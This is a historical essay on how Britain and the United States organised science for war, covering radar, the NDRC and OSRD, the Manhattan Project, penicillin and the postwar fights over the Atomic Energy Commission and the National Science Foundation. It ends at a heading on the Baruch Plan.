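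The chemist Henry Tizard chaired the small Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence. Its other members were the physiologist A. V. Hill, the physicist Patrick Blackett and Wimperis, and Rowe was its secretary. Tizard had tested military aircraft in the previous war, Hill had run research on anti-aircraft gunnery, and Blackett had served in the navy. These three already knew how officers worked, which many of Edison's colleagues had needed to learn.

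They also had easy access to ministers. Tizard sat on a defence research subcommittee under Lord Swinton, who became air minister in June 1935, and Winston Churchill joined it too. That access also caused trouble, because Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, got a seat on Tizard's committee and pressed for rival schemes, including small mines that would hang from parachutes in the bombers' path. Hill and Blackett resigned in 1936, and Swinton re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

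The idea for radar came from a question about a death ray. Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who headed the government's radio research station at Slough, whether radio waves could disable a pilot or melt metal. Watson-Watt passed the question to a colleague, Arnold Wilkins. Penley's *Early Radar History* reports that Wilkins ruled out any destructive effect but suggested that an aircraft would reflect enough energy for a receiver to detect it at a useful distance. The committee heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935.

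Wimperis then asked Air Marshal Hugh Dowding for £10,000. Dowding was interested but wanted a demonstration before committing scarce money, as Purbeck Radar recounts. On 26 February Wilkins and Watson-Watt took a receiver that had been used to measure the upper atmosphere to a field near Daventry. They carried it in a converted ambulance, a Morris according to the IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015), and used a BBC short-wave station as the transmitter. Wilkins had arranged two aerials so that the station's direct signal largely cancelled out and the weak reflection from a Heyford bomber could move a trace on a screen. The trace moved when the bomber was 8 miles away, according to Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus used by R.Watson Watt in 1935*.

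The Daventry test cost very little because it used mostly existing equipment. Funding followed, and four scientists had moved to Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast by 13 May, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. Their system sent out its own short pulses, unlike the Daventry equipment. An aircraft's distance was half the time between pulse and echo multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after one thousandth of a second meant the aircraft was about 93 miles away.

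In December 1935 the government approved five stations to cover the approaches to London. Only one station was working during an air exercise in September 1936, and it performed poorly, but trials the next year went well enough for the Treasury to approve a chain of about twenty stations in August 1937. This network, called Chain Home, began a continuous watch in April 1939. Watson-Watt had chosen a third-best design because he believed the second best would come too late and the best would never come. Chain Home used tall fixed masts and long wavelengths, and it missed low-flying aircraft until the air force added extra stations. The much more precise microwave sets that American laboratories developed from 1940 came too late to help in the summer of 1940.

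### From an echo to an interception

Detecting a bomber is of little use unless a fighter can reach it in time. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 100 miles in half an hour. A fighter of 1940 needed perhaps a quarter of an hour to take off and climb to 20,000 feet, and any delay in passing on a report reduced the time left to intercept.

Tizard therefore pushed for trials at Biggin Hill airfield, south of London, which began in 1936, before the chain existed. Controllers received the kind of position reports that radar would later supply and tried to guide fighters by radio to real aircraft. Tizard gave them a rule they could apply by eye. If the bombers' course makes an angle θ with the straight line between the fighters and the bombers, the fighters should set off at the same angle θ on the same side of that line. At equal speeds, the two courses form the equal sides of an isosceles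 triangle, and the aircraft meet at its tip. If the fighters are faster, they reach the meeting point first and wait there.

By 1940 radar operators telephoned their plots to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff compared conflicting reports and worked out a single track for each formation. They passed the tracks to operations rooms, and local controllers directed the squadrons by radio. The Chain Home stations faced out to sea, so the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed raiders inland by eye and ear. Britain had built an earlier version of this reporting network, with telephones and plotting tables, after German bombers attacked London in 1917, so radar added earlier warning to a method the air force already understood.

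Dowding's career also helped. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1935* lists him as the Air Ministry's head of research and development at the time of the Daventry test. He took over Fighter Command in July 1936, so the officer who had released the first money now had to make the system work. The Naval Consulting Board never had an officer who funded its work and then had to use the results.

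This was a narrow coalition of a few scientists, officers and ministers working in secret, and it had time, which the bodies of 1915 and 1916 lacked. Forty-nine months passed between the Daventry test and the start of the continuous watch. At the same pace, a project begun when Britain declared war in September 1939 would have been ready in October 1943. Wartime urgency would surely have shortened that, but hardly to the ten months or so before the Battle of Britain. Peace also meant that failures, such as the 1936 exercise, did little harm. The system still had faults when war came. On 6 September 1939 a false alarm sent up British squadrons, controllers mistook some of them for the enemy, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes. The quiet months that followed gave Fighter Command a chance to correct such faults.

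Several countries developed radar independently in the 1930s, and some German sets were better engineered than Chain Home, so fear of Germany does not explain the invention itself. It better explains how quickly Britain connected its radar to people who could act on it. In Hawaii on 7 December 1941, by contrast, US Army radar operators detected the approaching Japanese aircraft more than 100 miles out. They telephoned a report to a barely functioning information centre, where the officer on duty told them not to worry about it.

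## The American wartime research agency, 1940 to 1945

On 12 June 1940, two days before German troops entered Paris, the engineer Vannevar Bush brought President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists that would develop weapons with its own funding. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A formal order created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 27 June, and its members first met on 2 July. By comparison, the Naval Consulting Board of 1915 first met about three months after the navy secretary's request.

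Bush ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, and chaired NACA, the aeronautics committee founded in 1915. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), three other science administrators backed the plan: Karl Compton, president of MIT; James Conant, president of Harvard; and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences. All three joined Bush on the committee, which had eight members and no staff. The other members were the physicist Richard Tolman of Caltech, the patent commissioner, and one officer each from the Army and Navy.

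An older institution, the National Academy of Sciences, could have directed war research. It had sponsored the research council of the First World War, but according to National Academies Press, it objected to the suggestion that it take on this role in 1940.

The NDRC signed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but its powers were too narrow. It could show that a device worked but had to leave the engineering to the services. It had no medical programme, and it coordinated poorly with the military's own laboratories. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt placed it inside a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director, a new Committee on Medical Research, and funding from Congress.

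OSRD was created after the fall of France and more than five months before Pearl Harbor. By October 1941, its research had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. The Japanese attack therefore explains only the agency's later growth.

### How the agency worked

Bush reported to Roosevelt, and the NDRC's first money came from the president's discretionary funds. The civilian inventors of 1915 had depended on navy bureaus that did not want them. Bush faced similar resistance from the Naval Research Laboratory, which saw the NDRC as a competitor, but he won support from other naval offices and did not need the laboratory's money or consent.

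At its first meeting, the committee decided to place research with outside laboratories instead of building its own. The federal government had hardly ever done this except in agriculture. That summer, the committee surveyed universities' equipment and staff to learn which could start work quickly.

Most NDRC projects began in a specialist section, where scientists and officers discussed a military problem. The section drafted a plan and suggested a contractor, the committee voted at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. A project could pass review within a week. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contract described the problem in general terms, left the method to the researchers and required a report by a fixed date. It often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that good work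 would continue.

OSRD also paid overhead, a share of costs such as buildings and administration that don't arise from any single project. The rates were 50% for universities and 100% for firms, according to Gross and Sampat (2021) in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. These generous terms made it easier for employers to lend their best people.

Patents were harder to settle. The NDRC at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention it paid for, and several companies refused to sign because they feared losing control of products they had spent years developing with their own money. The committee then wrote a "long form" clause, which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free, irrevocable licence for military use. It kept the original "short form" for work where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, including most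 radar research at MIT. Medical contracts also generally used it.

By the end of 1942 the NDRC had 18 main divisions, each led by a specialist in its subject. The medical committee relied more on outside proposals, and more than thirty expert committees graded them. When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. This wasted some money but reduced the risk of losing a year on the wrong choice.

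Liaison officers connected each project to the service that would use it. The arrangement never worked smoothly, because the military kept reassigning the officers. Troops who tested new devices without help sometimes misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field.

### Where the money went

OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. Total research spending passed $536 million by mid-1946, about $348 million of it in the last three fiscal years. The first year's budget was about 18 times the National Research Council's total income during the First World War.

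The agency stayed small. It had 850 full-time paid employees at its peak and 1,500 personnel in all, while tens of thousands of scientists and engineers worked for its contractors. Its records list 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, but a few institutions received most of the money. The table gives Gross and Sampat's figures for the six largest contractors and lists each contractor's ties to the founding committee.

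| Contractor | Contract money | Share of OSRD research spending | Tie to the founding committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% | Compton was president, Bush a former vice president |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% | Tolman was on the faculty |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% | Conant was president |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% | None |
| Western Electric | $15.2 million | 3.3% | Owned by AT&T, where Jewett was a vice president |
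| University of California | $14.6 million | 3.2% | None |

The ten largest university contractors received 61.5% of the money, and the ten largest firms received 12.5%. Massachusetts, California and New York together took about 74% of NDRC funds. Much of this concentration came from two large laboratories, at MIT and Caltech. Radar accounted for 94% of MIT's money, and rockets and guided missiles accounted for 95% of Caltech's.

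### Microwave radar

Britain's Chain Home stations used wavelengths of ten metres or more. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. At ten metres, a beam about six degrees wide requires an aerial 100 metres across. At ten centimetres, it requires an aerial only one metre across, which an aircraft can carry. American researchers understood this in 1940, but they had no transmitter powerful enough at such short wavelengths.

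In 1940, a British mission led by Henry Tizard, who had chaired Britain's air defence committee, brought a cavity magnetron to the United States. The magnetron was a copper block with hollow chambers in which circling electrons produced strong microwaves. According to the Science History Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Vannevar Bush*, Britain handed the device over because it lacked the resources to develop it during the war.

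The NDRC put the work at MIT, which had a few microwave specialists and was near an airport and the sea. The new Radiation Laboratory, whose name disguised its purpose, opened on 10 November 1940, months before its contract was final. It started with about 20 scientists under the physicist Lee DuBridge. They were testing sets on MIT's roofs by January, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff eventually grew to nearly 4,000.

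DuBridge's staff expected to give manufacturers a working model and let them copy it. But few companies had the necessary experience, and those that did were busy with other war orders, so firms sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device and prepare the production drawings. Laboratory staff followed the sets into factories and then to bases and battlefronts, where they trained operators and worked out how to use the equipment. The NDRC rejected a suggestion to split the laboratory among several universities, because the parts of a radar system had to fit together. It did move work on radar jamming to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people.

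By 1945 the US military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. That was about thirty times what OSRD spent on radar at MIT, though other laboratories designed some of the equipment.

In the spring of 1943, about thirty months after the laboratory opened, Allied aircraft with ten-centimetre radar were finding surfaced German submarines whose warning receivers could not detect such short waves. British laboratories were also building microwave sets. Chain Home had taken 49 months, but the Americans began with a British transmitter and years of earlier radar research on both sides of the Atlantic. Without that head start, a laboratory founded in late 1940 would probably have affected the war much later.

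### Atomic fission up to the Army's takeover

Work on fission started before the NDRC existed. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, both refugees from Europe, urged Roosevelt to pay attention to uranium, and he appointed an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. The NDRC absorbed this committee in 1940 and removed its military members. According to *Vannevar Bush*, from the US energy department's technical information office (OSTI), Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped further publication on uranium.

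The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission would be useful in the war. They asked physicists not deeply involved in the work to review it, and the reviewers recommended a stronger effort but expected useful results to take years. Spending tripled but remained at a few hundred thousand dollars. Progress in Britain and America then persuaded more physicists that a bomb was feasible. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that the case still rested on laboratory data alone, and Roosevelt told him to proceed.

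The main obstacle was obtaining the explosive material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, which can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely U-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. One method, gaseous diffusion, pumped a uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules pass through slightly faster, and the greatest possible gain at each barrier is

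√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

where 352 and 349 are the masses of the heavier and lighter molecules. At that rate, even a perfect plant would need about 1,700 barriers in a row to raise the share of U-235 from 0.7% to 90%. Nobody had built anything like it.

OSRD therefore backed five methods of producing fuel for a bomb. Three separated U-235, by diffusion, centrifuge or electromagnets. The other two used a reactor, with either graphite or heavy water, to turn U-238 into plutonium. In 1942 the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before any was proven, and Bush and Conant suggested that the Army build them.

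On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Its experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, so the remaining problem was largely one of industrial scale. OSRD handed its fission work to the Army Corps of Engineers on 1 May 1943. By then it had written over 100 fission contracts worth $19 million, compared with $28 million for radar by the same date.

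Under General Leslie Groves, the Army's Manhattan Project had industrial companies run the production sites and concentrated bomb design at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times what OSRD had committed. OSRD, a small civilian agency, had narrowed the choices, but only the Army could manage construction on this scale. Bush, Conant and Tolman stayed on as advisers.

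The military pressed for speed because Germany might build a bomb first. The German army had decided early in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. American leaders did not know this, and their fear drove the project as much as a real German programme would have. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

During the war, the government controlled the new technology mostly through secrecy. Once a bomb looked likely, Roosevelt had Bush secure government ownership of fission patents, and every contractor agreed to change its contract. Congress had already given the Patent Office the power to keep inventions secret in 1940. At the height of the war, secrecy orders covered more than half of new patents in fields such as atomic energy and radar, and in some cases 90%, according to *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). The orders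 also slowed later work that might have built on the secret inventions.

### Penicillin

In 1941 the Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to the United States because British companies could not make enough penicillin for human tests. Scientists already knew of the drug, which came from a mould, so the problem was producing it in quantity. OSRD's medical committee brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together with an Agriculture Department laboratory that was good at growing moulds. The committee passed information among the companies, which were rivals and reluctant to cooperate, and negotiated waivers so that they could work together without antitrust trouble. The companies paid for their own early work.

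The companies also let the committee organise clinical testing. Doctors received scarce penicillin free and sent back detailed reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. The War Production Board then recruited 20 firms to mass-produce the drug. At about one million units per patient, monthly output was enough for about 40 patients in 1942, 117,500 in June 1944 and nearly 650,000 in June 1945.

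OSRD had also paid for research on synthetic penicillin, which failed during the war. Some firms allegedly hesitated to build fermentation plants because a successful synthetic drug would have made the plants obsolete.

In malaria research, too, existing knowledge was more useful during the war than new discoveries. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds, but the drug that protected Allied troops was atabrine, a German product from before the war. Chloroquine, the best-known result of the search, came too late for wartime use.

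### A small circle and its critics

Critics called the NDRC "an end run, a grab" by a few scientists. In a passage quoted by OSTI, Bush agreed, but said that using established channels would have meant delay and a risk of losing independence. The NDRC began as a narrow coalition whose leading members knew and trusted one another, ran institutions that could supply staff at once, and needed only the president's consent to start.

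The founders' prestige alone would not have been enough. Thomas Edison and George Ellery Hale were at least as eminent in 1916, but neither had money to commission research on this scale. Between the wars, American universities and companies had also built up scientific capabilities that earlier organisers lacked. The founders' connections best explain why the work started so quickly in 1940, but its later growth depended on Congress and the war. The first year's budget was little more than 1% of OSRD's eventual spending.

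Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, was the agency's most persistent critic. He objected that OSRD favoured big companies and a handful of universities over small firms and independent inventors, and that it let contractors keep patents on publicly funded work. He believed this also slowed wartime invention. His proposals for peacetime led to a long dispute with Bush over science funding.

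The table of contractors supports Kilgore's complaint about concentration. In a working-paper version of *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) suggest that the NDRC's ties to MIT may have helped the university win the radar laboratory, though there were also good technical reasons to choose it. They conclude that without a comparable agency that drew on a broader range of institutions, nobody can know whether the elite model was the most efficient one. The Naval Consulting Board's appeal to the public is evidence against opening wartime research to everyone. But Kilgore wanted to use more of the country's laboratories, a different approach that OSRD never really tested.

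Accounts of how well OSRD worked also need some caution, because many come from people who ran it and had views about postwar policy to defend.

### Germany and Japan

Danger alone was not enough to produce an agency like OSRD. Germany and Japan never created a civilian body with OSRD's money and access, although both eventually faced invasion and heavy bombing and the American mainland was never in comparable danger.

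Germany's army, navy and air force ran separate research programmes, and even the post office financed nuclear physics. The Reich Research Council, founded in 1937, could not command the services' laboratories, even after Hermann Göring took charge of it in 1942. The German army began its uranium project in September 1939, nine months before the NDRC existed, then passed most of it to the council in 1942. The regime also drafted many scientists as ordinary soldiers and recalled several thousand only late in the war. OSRD, by contrast, had an office that helped contractors' employees get draft deferments.

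Japan's army and navy sponsored separate uranium projects, one in Tokyo and the other in Kyoto. Japanese engineers had built a cavity magnetron by 1939, before the British built the one that Tizard's mission carried to America, but the two services developed radar separately. A Technology Board that the cabinet founded in 1942 did not unite their work.

Germany's divided research still produced jet fighters and the V-2 rocket, although the V-2 carried only about a ton of explosive and entered service in September 1944. Bush, by contrast, had ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because it had a better chance of being ready during the war. The United States also had rival services, but Bush had his own budget and could reach the president without going through the Army or the Navy.

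The comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisation. The United States was richer and safe from bombing, and it gained from British research and from scientists whom the Nazis had driven out of Europe. Timing may have mattered as much. In the summer of 1940 German leaders expected to win soon and had little reason to start projects that would take years. By 1943 the danger was obvious, but if a new agency had taken as long as the Radiation Laboratory to affect the fighting, Germany would have been defeated first. An external threat does not by itself produce an effective research agency, and it can come too late for a new agency to help.

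### Effects after the war

OSRD's spending also changed where Americans invented things. In the published version of *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) linked OSRD contracts and other archival records to US patents and identified 3,137 patented inventions funded by the wartime effort. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

The study divides the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster it calculates the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. It then follows patenting from 1930 to 1970 with the equation

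ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole country. The coefficient βₜ measures how strongly the wartime share is associated with patenting in year t, compared with 1930.

Before 1940, patenting followed similar trends in clusters with high and low OSRD shares. In the high-share clusters, it jumped during the war, fell back, and then rose for two decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, home of MIT and Harvard, communications patents grew nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back, and by 1965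 were more than ten times their prewar level.

Neither patents that cited OSRD inventions nor patents from former OSRD contractors drove this growth. The effect was similar in places with more and less government-funded invention after the war. New companies appeared and others moved in, which suggests that skilled people and firms were attracting others. Gross and Sampat estimate that, in electrical and electronic industries, counties with OSRD patents in an industry had about 90% more employment in it in 1980 than counties without them, but they had no prewar employment figures for comparison.

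OSRD looked for whoever could deliver fastest, so the places it funded were not a random sample, and it put a lot of money into electronics, which might have boomed anyway. For electrical and electronic patents alone, the study's estimate of the long-run effect was still about 40%, so a national electronics boom cannot account for all of it. The gains were entirely in counties already among the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s. Some of them may have been drawn from other places, because patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding.

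The study looked for a national effect by comparing the United States with Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. OSRD cannot explain all of that gap, because Britain ended the war short of money and France had been occupied.

The wartime model would be hard to copy for many other problems. OSRD worked mainly for the armed services, which knew roughly what they needed, paid for it and could order their people to use it. Gross and Sampat point out that a technology for cutting carbon emissions has to suit millions of households and firms in many countries. The Covid-19 response had a similar difficulty. OSRD also had a nearly unlimited budget, a public that largely agreed on the goal, and no older research bureaucracy to obstruct it. In a 1945 report to the president, Bush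 advised caution in applying wartime methods in peacetime. OSRD closed in 1947, while Congress was still arguing about what should replace it.

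## The fight over who would control atomic energy, 1945 to 1974

Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission just under a year after Hiroshima, but took nearly five years after the war to create a foundation for ordinary scientific research. During the war, a small circle of scientists and officers had run both kinds of work, and few people had challenged them.

### Two bills

Planning for peacetime began inside the wartime project. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Irvin Stewart, all senior figures in OSRD, proposed a law to control atomic energy. Two War Department lawyers turned it into a bill in the summer of 1945 and modelled the new agency on the Manhattan Project. Their first draft reserved four of nine seats on a commission for the military. It also limited the president's power to remove commissioners, because they wanted experts to run the agency with little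 political interference.

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in Congress on 3 October 1945. The commissioners would work part-time, and the agency would be managed by an administrator, who could be a serving military officer. According to the American Physical Society, people who broke the bill's secrecy rules would face up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Atomic Archive reports that Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves told the House that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power.

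Scientists disagreed about the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, though Fermi warned that America would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge had put up with military control during the war but refused to accept it in peacetime. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and lobbied Congress. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a union federation), the Farm Bureau and women's clubs among their allies.

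Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the May-Johnson bill. President Harry Truman then withdrew his support for it, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill. The table compares both bills with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Congress passed the next summer.

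| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Nine part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could serve as administrator and deputy | No exemption allowing serving officers to hold posts | An officer heads the weapons division, and a military committee can take disputes to the president through the service secretaries |
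| Information | Strict secrecy | Basic science free, technical details open to restriction | All data on weapons, fissionable material and atomic power secret until the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty for disclosure | Ten years in prison | Left to existing espionage law | Death, if the offender meant to injure the United States |

McMahon simplified the choice when he presented it as one between military and civilian control, since May-Johnson would also have created a commission with civilian members. The bills differed more in how easily military officers could run the agency and how far the president could control it.

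### How the spy scare changed the law

The final Act punished disclosure more severely than the bill the scientists had defeated. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the US energy department, traced this change in a 1980 study for the US Congress. McMahon's first draft had made "free dissemination" of basic science its leading principle. It tried to separate scientific results, which anyone could publish, from the techniques used to obtain them, which the commission could restrict.

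On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Groves told McMahon's committee behind closed doors that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. By April the committee had changed the title of the bill's information section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and replaced the distinction between science and technique with a new category, "restricted data". *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, dates the new military committee to the same month.

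The House went further. Conservatives called the bill a liberal plot to give the bomb's secret to the Soviet Union, and some proposed returning the whole project to the Army for five years. The bill survived a motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes, then passed by 265 to 79. Negotiators from the two chambers removed most of the House's amendments but kept the death penalty and a requirement that the FBI investigate anyone who would have access to restricted data.

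The senators were already concerned with secrecy before the spy news broke. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that they all wanted to keep "the secret", which scientists insisted did not exist, and that they argued mainly about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, complained that existing law did not clearly cover people who passed on military information without subversive intent or who discovered it privately. The spy scare strengthened the committee's support for secrecy while the bill's text was still easy to change.

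Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied against military control, told The Harvard Crimson that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been." America's allies fared worse, because the Act barred any exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, partners in the wartime project. A secret 1943 agreement had promised Britain continued cooperation, but the Senate had never seen it. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had known about the agreement. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only after Congress changed the law in 1958.

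### The commission and its overseers

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947 with more power over an industry than any other civilian agency had in peacetime. It owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Its contractors had to accept frequent inspections. It could make weapons only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Under Truman it also kept almost all the finished bombs, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the nuclear command history website The President and the Bomb. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all the bombs but could not use them without presidential authority.

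Civilian control brought few new people into the decisions. The Act created an advisory committee of nine civilian scientists and engineers. Oppenheimer was its first chairman, and its members included Conant and Lee DuBridge, who had run OSRD's radar laboratory.

The Act gave congressional oversight to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one handled all atomic energy legislation in both chambers. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so its members could question the commission using information that other legislators could not get. Such informed questioning is rare in the oversight of secret weapons. But few outsiders knew enough to judge how well the committee did this, and its members wanted a bigger atomic programme as much as the commission did, sometimes more.

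Very few people were involved in the decision to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the much more powerful weapon, and the commissioners opposed it three to two. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, urged Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The public learned of the debate before it ended largely because Senator Johnson, co-sponsor of the Army's original bill, mentioned it on television.

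Secrecy helped to limit the number of people involved in atomic energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first US statute to establish a programme to restrict information. Data in the restricted category was secret from the moment somebody produced it, even without government money, a principle officials later called "born classified". In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission opened most basic science to publication but withheld anything on fission, weapons or the properties of uranium and plutonium.

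In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning. Small centrifuge plants would be easy to hide, so the Atomic Energy Commission feared that the technology would help other countries build bombs. The next year it applied its secrecy rules to centrifuge firms even if they used no government data. Hewlett treats this as the commission's first step toward claiming control over private research.

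The restricted-data rules outlasted the commission. In 1979 the government used them to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material. The rules fit the ratchet effect better than most wartime powers do, because Congress wrote them after the war and made them permanent. Hewlett is the main authority for much of this history, but *The President and the Bomb* cautions that commission officials could change the official volumes he wrote for them.

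### Promoting reactors and regulating them

The 1946 Act let the commission set safety standards for anyone who used its material. That worked as a check on hospitals and universities, but the commission owned the largest and most dangerous plants, where it inspected its own work.

The conflict sharpened when Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Companies wanted access to reactor technology, and Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear industry. The law allowed private firms to own reactors under licence and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to protect public health and safety. The same five commissioners were now responsible for both tasks, so refusing to license an unsafe design made them look less successful at getting reactors built.

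*Controlling the Atom* (Walker 1984) devotes two chapters to an early case near Detroit, where the Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental type that makes more fuel than it burns. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to be confident the reactor could operate safely at that site. The commission withheld the report from the public and approved construction in August. Unions sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. The reactor partially melted down in 1966 but released little radiation.

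The Joint Committee did respond to the Detroit case. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was angry that the commission had kept the advisers' report from the committee, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports. The same law, the Price-Anderson Act, also helped the industry, which would not build reactors without more coverage than insurers would offer. It limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, of which the government would cover up to $500 million.

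By the late 1960s critics were attacking the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not properly applying a new environmental law when it licensed reactors. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Supporters of nuclear power also came to see it as a problem that the commission both promoted and regulated reactors, because a licence from a promoter did little to reassure the public.

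Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. It gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave research, along with the weapons laboratories and plants, to an Energy Research and Development Administration. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had added a reason to act by making an energy research agency attractive, but the case for an independent regulator came from domestic critics, courts and engineers.

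The United States had an atomic weapons programme for more than thirty years before it had a separate regulator for civilian reactors. Even then, the weapons plants stayed with an agency that largely regulated itself. Throughout that period, the government was good at keeping materials and information away from others but much weaker at making its own projects safe. Foreign threats gave officials a strong reason to guard materials and information, and often an excuse to neglect safety.

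### Bush, Kilgore and the science foundation

Bush also wanted to keep part of OSRD's method and apply it to ordinary research. His July 1945 report to the president, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, proposed a foundation that would pay universities for basic science. A part-time board of distinguished citizens would govern the foundation and choose its director, which would limit politicians' influence over it.

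Senator Harley Kilgore, a persistent critic of OSRD, wanted the president to appoint the director. He also wanted the government to own patents from research it paid for, spread some of the money across the states, and support social science. Both sides had bills in Congress within days of Bush's report. Some of the same people worked on atomic energy legislation. AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*, for example, lists a government lawyer's files on both sets of legislation.

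A compromise bill passed the Senate in July 1946 but not the House. In 1947 Congress passed a bill closer to Bush's design, and Truman vetoed it because it would have let part-time private citizens whom the president could not control spend public money. The law that created the National Science Foundation in May 1950 let the president appoint both the director and the board, and left most patent questions to be settled case by case. The foundation's first budget was $225,000, compared with $6.2 million for OSRD in its first year.

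The wartime agreement had been weaker than it looked. The dispute had already begun by 1942, when Kilgore introduced his first science bill, but during the war Roosevelt could back Bush's agency and leave the permanent questions open. Once the danger had passed, nobody had to compromise. The delay also mattered because other agencies took over the work. The navy gained a permanent Office of Naval Research on 1 August 1946, the day Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, and the office became a leading patron of university science. The atomic commission paid for much of the research in physics, and the National Institutes of Health took over many of OSRD's medical contracts. By 1950 the foundation was a small newcomer in a field with large military sponsors.

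Atomic energy moved faster partly because fear of the Soviet Union kept it urgent, and partly because somebody had to run the Army's factories and laboratories, which had tens of thousands of workers. Universities, by contrast, could manage for a few years without a foundation. We can't tell from these two cases how much each reason contributed.

### The Baruch Plan

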